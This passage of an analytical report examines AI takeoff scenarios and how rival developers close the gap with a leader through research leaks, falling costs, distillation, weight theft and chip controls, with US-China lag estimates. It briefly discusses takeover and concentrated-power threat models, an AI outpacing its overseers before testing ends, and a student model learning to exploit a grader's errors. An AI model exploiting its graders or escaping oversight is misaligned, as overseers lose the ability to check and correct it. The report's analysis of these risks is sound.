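The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 until the Soviet test of 29 August 1949. It had about 50 in mid-1948, enough to destroy cities but not to occupy the Soviet Union, which had a huge army in Europe. The Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin that June despite the bombs, and the Americans responded with an airlift. They had also shown little interest in using the monopoly for conquest. In 1946 they proposed putting atomic energy under international control, but the Soviet Union rejected the proposal.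 A determined rival could also afford the technology, since the Manhattan Project cost about 0.4% of American GDP in its peak year.

Four years might be worth much more in AI, because an AI system may help to build its successor, which a bomb can't do. In the discussion under *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011*, one commenter argues that a four-year delay would be very long for a project whose AI was already improving itself. By the commenter's account, Hanson considers the Manhattan Project a wartime anomaly and points out that attempts to restrict encryption and supercomputers didn't work for long. The commenter replies that governments had much less to gain from secrecy in those cases.

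Britain's industrial lead lasted far longer and helped the country acquire an enormous empire, but Britain never controlled the world. It restricted the emigration of skilled workers until 1824 and the export of many machines until 1843, though Kokotajlo writes that spies and entrepreneurs still got blueprints and expertise past customs. Samuel Slater, for instance, memorized the design of a cotton mill, left England in 1789 and built one in Rhode Island. The lead also belonged to thousands of competing firms, which no one could direct towards conquest.

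Kokotajlo argues that an AI project would leak much less than a whole economy. That is plausible for one secretive laboratory, but Britain is a better comparison for a country whose AI companies sell their products abroad and hire foreign researchers.

Neither example can show how misalignment would change, because bombs and looms have no goals of their own. In a slow takeoff, a single developer would be freer than one with several rivals to pause for a year to fix a flaw, because it could do so without losing first place. But secrecy would keep outside researchers from finding flaws, and there would be no independently built system to fall back on.

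Outsiders would have fewer chances to misuse the technology, although they could still try to steal it. The developer itself would be more dangerous. If a government builds an AI to crush its opponents, the system does what its developer intended, so this falls outside Shah and colleagues' definition of misuse and belongs with the structural danger of concentrated power. Accidents would be less likely to start a war between AI systems, but one faulty update could affect everyone who relied on the only supplier.

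Other countries would still be rivals, and they might sabotage the project or attack before its lead became permanent. In a slow takeoff, they would have years to consider either move, but also to negotiate.

If takeoff lasted weeks instead, the developer would be just as dominant, but courts, voters and foreign governments would have almost no time to restrain it. An AI might also become more capable than its overseers before they had finished testing it.

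### Whether these combinations are too unlikely to matter

Caplan thinks the world economy will never double in a year, let alone in a month, because there are too many political, economic, technological and social bottlenecks. If he's right, the age of em won't happen as Hanson describes it. Three companies could still go through takeoff within weeks of each other, since AI research can accelerate even if factories and governments don't keep pace.

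In a fast takeoff, several developers can stay level only if they start almost together or if ideas spread between them while it is under way. Critch's flash economy meets the second condition because the company gives its software away. Hanson expected a single winner to be rare. In the 2011 debate, he thought it quite unlikely that one team could go from tiny to taking over the world within a few weeks.

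The unusual combinations can matter even if they are less likely. Suppose, for illustration, that the chances are 40% for fast takeoff with one developer, 10% for fast with several, 45% for slow with several and 5% for slow with one. A government that saw a fast takeoff coming and prepared only for a single developer would be wrong one time in five. It might spend its few months trying to restrain one company when it should have been negotiating a truce among three.

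The chance of a slow takeoff with one developer also depends on governments, which could bring it about by merging their companies into a national project or by agreeing to ban all projects except one. An official deciding whether to do this can't dismiss that scenario as unlikely.

Both combinations may be unstable, however. Hanson expects the most successful groups of em copies to gain a growing share of jobs and capital, so a world with many powerful actors could end up with a few. Racing might then be the main danger at first, and concentrated power the main danger later. A monopoly in a slow takeoff can end when a second country catches up, as the American nuclear monopoly did in 1949, so a government that relies on one needs a plan for that.

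## How rivals catch up with the leader

A company that wants to catch up with the leader in AI can learn from the leader's papers, products and former employees, wait for costs to fall, train on the answers of the leader's models, or steal the models' weights. Stolen weights mainly shorten the diffusion lag, the time a capability takes to spread from the leader to others. A better training method is no use to customers today but may speed up the development of every later model, so the spread of methods shrinks the leader's margin more than the theft of weights does.

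The times in this table are rough.

| Channel | What a rival gains | How fast | What blocks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published research | Methods | Days to read, months to apply | Secrecy |
| Moving staff | Practical know-how, including what failed | Weeks to months | Contracts, pay, immigration rules |
| Proof that a result is possible | Confidence that the work will pay off | At once | Keeping results quiet |
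| Falling cost | The means to reach a fixed level | Months to years | Limits on chips |
| Distillation | Skills that show in a model's answers | Days to start collecting, longer to train | Account checks, hidden reasoning |
| Theft | Weights or trade secrets | Hours to days for weights | Security |

### Papers, staff and proof

Rivals can read a paper the day it appears, but they need engineers, data and chips to turn it into a working model. Developers can keep rivals from learning their methods this way by not publishing them, and the leading developers have mostly stopped doing so. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) points out that OpenAI described the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but gave almost no such details for GPT-4 in 2023. Secrecy protects the leader because a lead shrinks in clock time when most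 ideas are public, as in Kokotajlo's model.

Some followers still publish their methods. Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) credits the Chinese company DeepSeek with multi-head latent attention, which reduces the memory a model needs for long texts, and with a form of sparse attention, which lets a model skip much of the text at each step. American companies can use these methods too, and they have more chips, so a follower that publishes its methods may do nothing to close the gap by doing so.

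Once companies stop publishing, employees who change jobs become a more important source of knowledge for rivals. Pilz and his co-authors thought in 2023 that efficiency improvements were spreading mainly this way. A researcher who moves can tell a new employer which experiments failed and how to rescue a training run that has gone wrong, which papers usually leave out. Much of this is useful within weeks. But one person knows only part of a large project and can't bring along the old employer's chips. Trade-secret law, high pay and immigration rules all slow this spread of knowledge, though Britain's limits on emigration didn't stop Samuel Slater from taking its textile technology to the United States. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) lists researchers returning home among the ways China acquires American capabilities.

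A rival can also benefit just from learning that something works. Suppose a laboratory has five ideas for a new kind of model, and each would cost $20 million to test. Success would be worth $150 million, but the laboratory thinks there is only a 30% chance that one of the ideas will work. If it tested them one at a time, it would spend $88 million and earn $45 million on average, so it doesn't try. Then a competitor demonstrates such a model without explaining how it works. If the laboratory is now sure that one of its five ideas is right, it can expect to spend $60 million finding it and earn $150 million, which makes the search worthwhile.

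OpenAI's o1 may have helped rivals catch up when it showed in September 2024 that training a model to reason at length works, although OpenAI hid the full reasoning from users. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later. DeepSeek may already have been working on the idea, so the dates don't show how much time o1 saved it. A company that sells its models can hardly keep rivals from learning that a method works, since customers have to know what they are buying, but a secret government project could.

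### Falling costs and the leader's advantage

A rival will spend less to reach the leader's present level if it waits, even if it learns nothing from the leader. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. OpenAI spent at least $4.6 million on computing to train GPT-3 in 2020, and two years later Mosaic said it could match the model for a tenth of the price.

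Pilz and colleagues explain what such savings do to competition with a simple model. A developer spends i dollars on training and gets performance p:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

The function f_h converts dollars into a number of calculations, and f_a converts those calculations into performance, such as accuracy on a test. Better chips raise f_h and better algorithms raise f_a. Each year, a fixed level of performance therefore costs less (the access effect), and a fixed amount of money buys more performance (the performance effect).

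In a hypothetical example, a large investor, a medium-sized company and an individual all want some "Capability X". At first, none of them can afford to train a model that has it. After one round of improvements the large investor can, after a second the company can, and after a third the individual can. By then all three have access to X, but the large investor still leads because its newest model is far beyond X.

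Prices for using AI show how fast this can happen. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model scored 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 a question.

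Suppose that a large research job costs $1 million today at the necessary level of performance.

| | Today | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the same job | $1 million | $77,000 | $5,900 | $455 |
| Today's price of what $1 million will buy | $1 million | $13 million | $169 million | $2.2 billion |

The first row shows the access effect, and the second shows the performance effect. A company with $50,000 could afford the job after about 14 months, and an individual with $1,000 could afford it after about 32 months. By the time the individual can afford it, the leader's $1 million will buy work that would cost $1 billion today.

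The waiting times depend heavily on the task. Roodman and Bye found that costs fell 7- to 10-fold a year on game-like puzzles and 16- to 19-fold on mathematics, so the individual might wait 28 to 43 months. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites another estimate of only about 3-fold a year for one mathematics competition, which would make the wait nearly six years. Costs fall fastest soon after a model first reaches a score, at 66% a quarter, and at about half that rate two years later. This helps the medium-sized company more than the individual, because the company needs only the early part of the decline.

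Readers of the Epoch AI article also objected that real work involves retries and human checking, which may get cheaper much more slowly than answers to test questions. They added that AI companies lose money, so investors may be paying for some of the fall in price. A rival with its own chips wouldn't get any such subsidy.

Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, argues that open models are less of a threat than they seem because frontier models are getting cheaper at every level too. This is a good argument about commercial competition, but it does little to reduce concerns about misuse, since someone who needs a fixed level of help to build a weapon can use any model that provides it, even if the leader has a better one.

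### How far spending alone would leave a rival behind

The 13-fold figure is for running models, and training costs may fall at a different rate. Pilz, Heim and Brown's two examples work out at between three- and fourfold a year. If two developers use equally good methods and keep their budgets level, the follower's lag in years is:

lag = ln R / ln g

Here R is the ratio of their budgets and g is the yearly gain in efficiency. With a tenfold difference in budget, the follower is about 22 months behind if efficiency improves 3.5-fold a year and 14 months behind if it improves sevenfold. Faster efficiency gains shorten the lag, but the leader still has ten times as much to spend.

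According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic, the American developer of Claude, spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Yet Epoch AI estimates that the best Chinese models have lagged behind the leading models by an average of seven months since 2023.

A lag of seven months is not so surprising even without copying, because other factors could explain the other 15 months. Some Chinese companies have larger budgets than MiniMax or Zhipu AI, and budgets also grow. If both developers increase their spending fourfold a year, the follower's resources grow 14-fold a year once efficiency is included, so a tenfold difference in budget puts it only ten or eleven months behind. Efficiency may also have improved faster in language models than in the older examples.

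How quickly a rival catches up depends heavily on whether it can keep raising its budget. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's computing costs are growing fourfold a year and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If a rival with a tenth of the leader's budget kept its spending flat for a year while the leader's grew at that rate, the leader would be spending 40 times as much. The rival would then need about 35 months to reach the leader's latest level, instead of 22. Large developers may widen the gap further with secret algorithms and their own chips, which Google, Meta and Amazon design.

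The leader's advantage shrinks once performance on a task can't improve further. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a richer developer can hardly do better than a poor one. Pilz et al. call this a performance ceiling. A leader at the ceiling may still keep its customers by building the model into products they already use. In a direct contest such as financial trading, however, even a tiny performance advantage can be very valuable. If a dangerous capability has a ceiling, a defender may be unable to get a better model than the attacker, and would then have to rely on having more copies or on the task favouring defence.

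When a developer releases a model's weights, others can use the model without paying to train it. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* found that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less. An individual could not afford to train most of these models but can download them. Companies also use open models. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, reports that prominent American developers now build products on Chinese ones. For example, the coding company Cursor based its Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Cursor says the original model accounted for only about a quarter of the computing used, so Cursor did much of the training itself.

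### How distillation works

Even if the leader keeps its weights private, a rival can still learn from its model's answers through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, one. Geoffrey Hinton and others introduced it in 2015 as a way to train a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". Developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions, and OpenAI offers customers tools for doing so. The dispute is over companies that distil a competitor's model without permission.

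Training has several stages. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection. In supervised fine-tuning, it imitates good solutions to problems. In reinforcement learning, it tries problems and receives rewards for solving them. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes four ways another company's model can help with this training.

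| Method | What the stronger model supplies | Where it enters training |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data | New examples, scenarios and tasks | Pre-training and fine-tuning, and as problems for reinforcement learning |
| Reasoning traces | Step-by-step working | Pre-training and fine-tuning |
| Data cleaning | Removal of duplicates, errors and poor text | Pre-training and fine-tuning |
| Grading | Judgements of the student's attempts | Rewards in reinforcement learning |

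A developer that wants its model to repair software could ask a stronger model to invent thousands of faulty programs as synthetic data. Correct repairs show the developer's model what to produce, and reasoning traces also show it how to find the fault, including which explanations to rule out. A stronger model could then remove examples whose repairs don't work, so that the developer's model doesn't learn to imitate mistakes.

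In grading, the student model does the work and the stronger model, its teacher, only judges it. A simple program can check a sum, but it takes a very capable model to check whether a large piece of software still works after being translated into a new programming language. The student can find solutions that the teacher would never have written, so in principle grading lets it surpass the teacher. If the teacher makes mistakes in grading, though, the student may learn to exploit them.

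These methods work better together. A better pre-trained model gains more from fine-tuning, and a fine-tuned model can solve more of the problems in reinforcement learning. But a rival can't work out the leader's architecture from its model's answers, or the techniques that make the model cheap to run. It also still needs chips to train its own model on whatever it collects.

### The scale of the campaigns

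In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude, which Anthropic doesn't sell access to in China. Anthropic accused a fourth company, Alibaba, in June. *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic wrote to American senators about nearly 29 million exchanges by Alibaba's Qwen laboratory between April and June.

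CNAS quotes researcher Nathan Lambert's estimate that the first 16 million exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models process. That is roughly 9,400 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. The last column below applies this per-exchange range to each company, although some may have used much longer exchanges than others.

| Company | Exchanges | Main targets | Estimated tokens |
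|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, politically acceptable answers | 1.4–3.8 billion |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, computer use, vision | 32–85 billion |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use | 122–325 billion |
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | Reasoning, software engineering, long tasks | 270–720 billion |

For comparison, CNAS cites an estimate that DeepSeek used 6.4 billion tokens to fine-tune R1. Even a third of the tokens from the first three companies would be about 8 to 21 times that number, though CNAS says it would be larger by "orders of magnitude". The campaigns were so unequal that MiniMax's share would be many times the size of the R1 set, while DeepSeek's would be smaller than it. DeepSeek seems to have wanted particular help, such as grading and written-out reasoning, more than volume.

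Rivals can start copying a new model soon after its release. MiniMax was collecting answers from Anthropic's models to train on when Anthropic released a new one, and within 24 hours MiniMax had redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model. It still had to train on the answers and test the result, so the full delay was longer.

### How much distillation matters

Anthropic says that the rapid advances of these laboratories depend "in significant part" on American models. CNAS agrees that distillation matters greatly, arguing that capable companies in a highly competitive market wouldn't put so much effort into it if it didn't help. A researcher at Fudan University has said that Chinese companies must stop relying on shortcuts, and a former ByteDance engineer appeared to confirm that distillation is widespread. China also has few firms that sell expert-written data or reinforcement learning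 environments, so its developers may be getting these from American models.

The effort that rivals put into distillation is weaker evidence of a large benefit than it seems, because distillation is cheap. At an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens, 150 billion to 400 billion tokens would cost $1.5 million to $4 million. A company that spends hundreds of millions on training would pay that even for a small improvement. The lack of a training-data industry in China is better evidence, since Chinese companies must get their data from somewhere, though they may also be making it themselves.

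Fudan University replies that distillation can't replace deeper innovation, citing DeepSeek's attention methods and the growing role of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from feedback instead of imitating answers. It also accuses American companies of a double standard, since researchers at Stanford and Berkeley trained early models on outputs from OpenAI's GPT models or on conversations with them.

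The examples of Chinese innovation are real, but most concern the cost of running a model, and a company that invents a cheaper architecture can also copy a competitor's skills. Using reinforcement learning doesn't rule out distillation either, because Anthropic says that DeepSeek used Claude for grading, which is part of reinforcement learning. According to the critique itself, American restrictions will raise the cost of the later stages of training and leave a shortage of good synthetic data, at least for a while, which would be strange if distillation hardly mattered.

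*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) argues that distillation, or training on answers from frontier models, gives a new model a very good start in learning to reason but is far from the main cause of Chinese progress. It says distillation is most useful early on, before a model can solve enough problems to learn from its own attempts.

Nobody can yet say who is right. CNAS admits that measuring the contribution would mean training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data. Outsiders have neither the model nor the data, and the experiment would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Chinese models come closer to American ones on practical coding tests than on abstract puzzles, but this could be because coding skills are easier to copy or because Chinese companies care more about coding. SCSP, another American policy group, likewise warns in *China's Adversarial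 AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* that a narrowing gap doesn't establish its cause.

Distillation is useful enough that several large companies have done a lot of it, and losing it would probably hurt them for a time. The evidence doesn't suggest that Chinese progress would stop without it.

### What blocking distillation would do to the lag

Anthropic has built tools to detect suspicious patterns of use, tightened its checks on some types of account and begun sharing technical information with other companies. It is also trying to make Claude's answers less useful for training without making them worse for customers, which is difficult because a clear, correct explanation helps both customers and anyone training a model on it. Many American developers already hide their models' full reasoning. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have cooperated through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry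 body, and in April 2026 the White House called for companies and government to share more information with each other. CNAS notes that privacy promises to cloud customers limit how much companies can share.

How much ending distillation would widen the gap depends on how fast a rival would progress without it. Suppose the rival's own work moves it forward 80% as fast as the leader, and distillation makes up the rest. Ending distillation would hardly change the gap at first, but the rival would then fall another 2.4 months behind every year. If the rival's own pace already matched the leader's, it would lose only the quick start that distillation gives it after each new release, and the gap would soon settle at a new level.

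The effect of a pause by the leader would depend on where a rival's capabilities come from. tilmanr and Schaeffer distinguish China's homegrown capabilities from those it gets from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and other routes. They argue that the size of today's gap matters less than how it would change if American companies slowed down. A rival that depends on American models would slow down too, because it would run out of better answers to train on. A rival with strong research of its own would keep going and might overtake the leader. Two rivals that are both seven months behind could therefore leave a cautious leader with very different amounts of time.

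The leader can also keep its best model inside the company, where rivals can't query it. This prevents distillation completely while the model stays internal, but the company gives up the revenue from selling it.

### Stealing weights and secrets

A thief who copies the weights gets all of the model's abilities, including any that the developer had blocked for ordinary customers. The thief can also train other models on its outputs without limits on volume, and can see all of its reasoning. Pilz and colleagues list competitors, states and major terrorist groups among those who might try to steal weights.

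The large size of a model's file makes it somewhat harder to steal. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, an open model, has 1.6 trillion parameters, for example. At one byte each, a file of that size would take about a day and a half to send at 100 megabits a second, and almost five months if the developer limited outgoing traffic to one megabit a second. This is one reason to control how much data can leave the servers that hold a model, as well as who can log in to them. Limiting traffic wouldn't stop someone from walking out with a storage drive, so physical security and checks on employees matter too.

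Trade secrets are much smaller than model weights. A few pages on how to train a model more efficiently could be worth more to a well-equipped rival than the weights, which become outdated when the leader releases its next model. A terrorist group would prefer the weights, because it wants something that works now and can't train a frontier model. Strong protection for weights therefore does most to slow the spread of capabilities to dangerous small groups, while a leader worried about another state also has to protect its methods.

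### Chip controls as a brake

Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. By the formula above, halving a rival's computing power adds between six and seven months to its lag if budgets stay constant and efficiency grows 3.5-fold a year. If spending also grows fourfold a year, the same cut adds about three months. Controls therefore work best when they both reduce a rival's initial computing power and stop it from growing.

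China's main alternative to the American chipmaker Nvidia is Huawei, which is short of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable memory to fall from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028 as Chinese production grows. Over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory should rise from nearly threefold to ninefold. Together, these estimates imply that Huawei will produce about 0.5% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 1% in 2028. If Huawei smuggled in ten times its own memory supply in 2028, it would roughly match Nvidia's memory supply but produce only about 11% as much computing power. Epoch AI also finds that export controls restrict Huawei's most important ways of expanding.

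These figures overstate the gap between the countries, because Chinese companies also use Nvidia chips that they bought, smuggled or rented abroad. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips for training, partly because the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented. They can still train on domestic chips at a higher cost. The shortage also gives them a reason to work on efficiency, and advances such as DeepSeek's methods for saving memory make up for some of the missing compute.

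Governments can quickly ease a rival's shortage of chips by allowing exports. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, estimates that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. That would help Chinese laboratories close the gap in models and build much larger data centres.

Distillation and chip controls partly work against each other. CNAS points out that American servers generate the data for distillation, which leaves Chinese companies' scarce chips free for other uses. Anthropic stresses that a company still needs advanced chips to distil on a large scale. Controls would thus make distillation more attractive while limiting how much of it a company could do.

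Even strict chip controls do little to stop small groups from misusing AI. The controls restrict the large numbers of chips that a company needs to train a frontier model and serve it to millions of people. Once somebody releases the weights of a model that fits on a consumer graphics card, a person can misuse it with a single card.

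## How far rivals trailed the frontier from 2024 to 2026

Copying, theft and falling costs help rivals catch up with the leader, while chip controls and smaller budgets hold them back. Researchers measure the net effect as a lag in months, but their estimates differ widely. In April 2026 DeepSeek released V4 Pro, an open-weight model. By DeepSeek's own tests, it was about as capable as American models that were two months old. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested it and put it about eight months behind.

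### Counting the months

The usual way to measure a follower's lag is to find the first leading model that scored at least as high as the follower's model and count the months between the two releases. Epoch AI does this with its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines dozens of benchmarks into one score. The index uses a statistical fit to find the ability level for each model and the difficulty level for each benchmark that best explain all the results, so it can compare models tested on different benchmarks.

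The scale is defined by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150. The table lists Epoch AI's scores for some leading closed models as of May 2026.

| Release | Model | Developer | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 | OpenAI | 150.0 |
| 18 November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 153.5 |
| 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 154.2 |
| 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex | OpenAI | 155.9 |
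| 19 February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 156.6 |
| 5 March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 157.7 |
| 23 April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 159.4 |

Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model with a score of 151.6, on 20 April 2026. It was five months behind Gemini 3 Pro, the first model in the table to score at least that high. GPT-5 scored slightly lower than Kimi K2.6.

On the day of its release, Kimi K2.6 was 6.1 points below GPT-5.4 Pro, the best model in the table. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, and the gap grew to 7.8 points. Kimi K2.6's lag in time was still five months, because it is measured from Gemini 3 Pro's release.

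A lag measured from a single model can change a lot with a small change in that model's score. If Kimi K2.6 had scored 1.6 points lower, GPT-5 would have matched it, and the lag would have been more than eight months. Epoch AI's margin of error for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3, so the data can't reliably distinguish a lag of five months from one of eight. The counting rule also slightly understates the lag, because the first leading model to pass a score usually exceeds it by some margin. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, scored almost 2 points higher than Kimi K2.6.

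A lag also grows by a month every month until the follower releases a better model. If no open model had improved on Kimi K2.6 by late June, the lag would have reached seven months.

These estimates all measure how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level. Governments often care more about how long the follower will need to reach the leader's current level. Nobody can measure that until the follower gets there, and it may take much longer than these estimates suggest if the leader has just made a large jump.

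### How the lag changed

In late 2022, some experts put the United States three years or more ahead of China, according to *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026). By January 2025 the gap was months. DeepSeek's R1 matched o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, on several benchmarks 4.3 months after OpenAI released it.

Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, put the same catch-up at 8.5 months. On their mix of tests, the original R1 was 12 points short of the new reasoning models, and DeepSeek closed that gap only with an updated R1 in May 2025. They argue that no single set of tests can track the lag over several years, because developers master each test and then lose interest in it. They therefore divide the period into three eras, each with its own tests, and measure how long open models took to match the first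 closed model of each era. The third era, of models that can carry out long tasks by themselves, begins with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Kimi K2.6 passed that model after 4.8 months, and Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the time to catch up halves with each era.

That trend has only three points, and it depends on which closed model counts as the first. GPT-5.2 came out within weeks of Opus 4.5 and scored higher on the tests. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI), took six months to pass GPT-5.2. Measured from that model's release, the time to catch up has fallen by less than a third since the reasoning era.

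Other measures differ on whether the lag grew or shrank. yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* applies the counting rule to the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. On that index, the lag falls from 9.8 months for DeepSeek V3, in December 2024, to between 2 and 3.5 months in 2026. But by the ECI scores that Epoch AI published in October 2025, o1-preview had reached V3's level only three and a half months before V3 came out, so the gap to close was much smaller.

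By Epoch AI's own averages, the best open-weight models were three months and about 7 points behind in October 2025, and four months and 8 points behind between January and May 2026. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes this as a slight widening, but it may not be real, because Epoch AI re-estimates old scores as new results come in. Its estimate of the gap between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, for example, fell from about 6 points in October 2025 to less than 3 by May 2026. A one-point increase is weak evidence of a trend when re-estimation has changed another gap by more than that.

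Epoch AI's average of seven months for Chinese models, by contrast, goes back to 2023. Before Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, Chinese open models were clearly further behind the frontier than the best open models from anywhere. Since then the two lags have been almost the same, because most of the best open models have been Chinese. The open-weight gap in 2025 and 2026 is therefore also a rough measure of the gap between the United States and China.

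### Public and private tests

A developer can tune its model to a public test, sometimes without meaning to, because the questions are online and get into the training data. This is much harder if the questions are secret. In the first half of 2026, open models were about 4 to 6 months behind closed models on nine public benchmarks and about 8 to 10 months behind on eight private ones. These figures measure the time between a closed model passing a set score and an open model passing the same score, with the scores usually set 5 percentage points apart. On both kinds of benchmark, the gap was smallest around the release of R1 and has grown since.

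The gaps measured on private tests may be too large. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, and a faulty setup can lower a model's scores. OpenAI also had access to questions from FrontierMath, one of the private tests, which may have helped its models reach high scores early.

Poor hosting can't explain CAISI's estimate that V4 Pro trailed the frontier by eight months, since CAISI ran the model itself and checked its setup by reproducing DeepSeek's published result on a science test. CAISI also chose its nine tests, two of which were not public, before it saw any results. V4 Pro scored 800 on CAISI's overall scale, and GPT-5.5, which came out at about the same time, scored 1,260. Every 200 points roughly triples the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5 has about a 93% chance of solving a task that V4 Pro has an even chance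 of solving.

CAISI found a smaller lag two months later. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rated the model about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which was six months older. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which would mean a lag of two months at most. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 and Claude Mythos Preview, a very strong model Anthropic launched in April, show how much the choice of test matters.

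| Test | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (OTIS AIME) | 98.6% | 99.5% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 91.4% | 92.9% |
| Fixing faults in real software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 75.3% | 89.6% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench, not public) | 41.7% | 80.1% |

Both models score close to full marks on the first two tests, so those tests hardly distinguish them. On PortBench, Mythos Preview scored almost twice as high. Someone could therefore cite one test to argue that the gap has closed, or another to argue that it's enormous.

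### Kimi K3 and the claims of a near-tie

The strongest claims that China had caught up followed Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI announced on 16 July 2026. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, almost twice as many as V4 Pro. Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks, and K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's newer Claude Fable 5 on 12. Opus 4.8 was then seven weeks old and GPT-5.6 Sol was one week old. Chow wrote within days that the American lead had "seemingly shrunk from months to weeks".

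scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, disagrees. About two-thirds of Moonshot's benchmarks tested vision or agentic work, in which a model uses tools to carry out a task in many steps. None tested long documents, and there was very little serious mathematics. On the Artificial Analysis index, Kimi K3 was only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind, but agentic tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of that index. scaling01 calculated a preliminary ECI of 155.5 for Kimi K3, which put it 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. Smooth trends fitted to each country's models give larger lags, of 2.9 months on the Artificial Analysis index and 6.1 months on ECI. If the trends continue, Chinese models will overtake American ones on the first index in late 2027 and never on the second.

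Results from outside Moonshot's list support the larger figures. Kimi K3 did worse on FrontierMath than GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old. Government testers also found Kimi K3 well below the leaders in cyber skills (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

The three Chinese models that drew the most attention in 2026 all look much closer to the frontier on some measures than on others. The figures are lags in months.

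| Model | Developer's own results | Artificial Analysis index | ECI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April) | 2 | 2.2 | – | 8 |
| GLM-5.2 (June) | 2 or less, coding only | 3.4 | – | 6 |
| Kimi K3 (July) | Roughly level | 1.2–1.6 | 4.4–5.3 | – |

Later claims of a near-tie mostly use percentages. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, a ChinaTechNews report from July 2026, cites figures from the research service Bloomberg Intelligence showing that Chinese models performed 9% below American ones in May and 6% below in June, after averaging 10% to 15% below over the previous year. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reports that the gap fell further, to around 3%, after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September. It also cites Stanford's AI Index, which put the gap at 2.7% in March, two months before Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 9%.

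A model can score only slightly below the leader and still be months behind. Kimi K2.6 trailed GPT-5.4 Pro by five months, although its ECI was only 4% lower. The percentage is also arbitrary, because the ECI scale has no natural zero. Subtracting 100 points from every score would leave the models equally far apart but turn the 4% gap into 11%.

On a test with a maximum score, the percentage gap also tends to shrink as scores near the maximum, even if the rival stays the same number of months behind. Suppose the leader scores 50, 80 and 95 in successive half-years, and a rival gets each score six months later. The rival is 38% behind when the leader reaches 80, but only 16% behind when the leader reaches 95. Bloomberg Intelligence's figures may reflect real progress by Chinese companies, but they don't measure how much the lead has shrunk in months.

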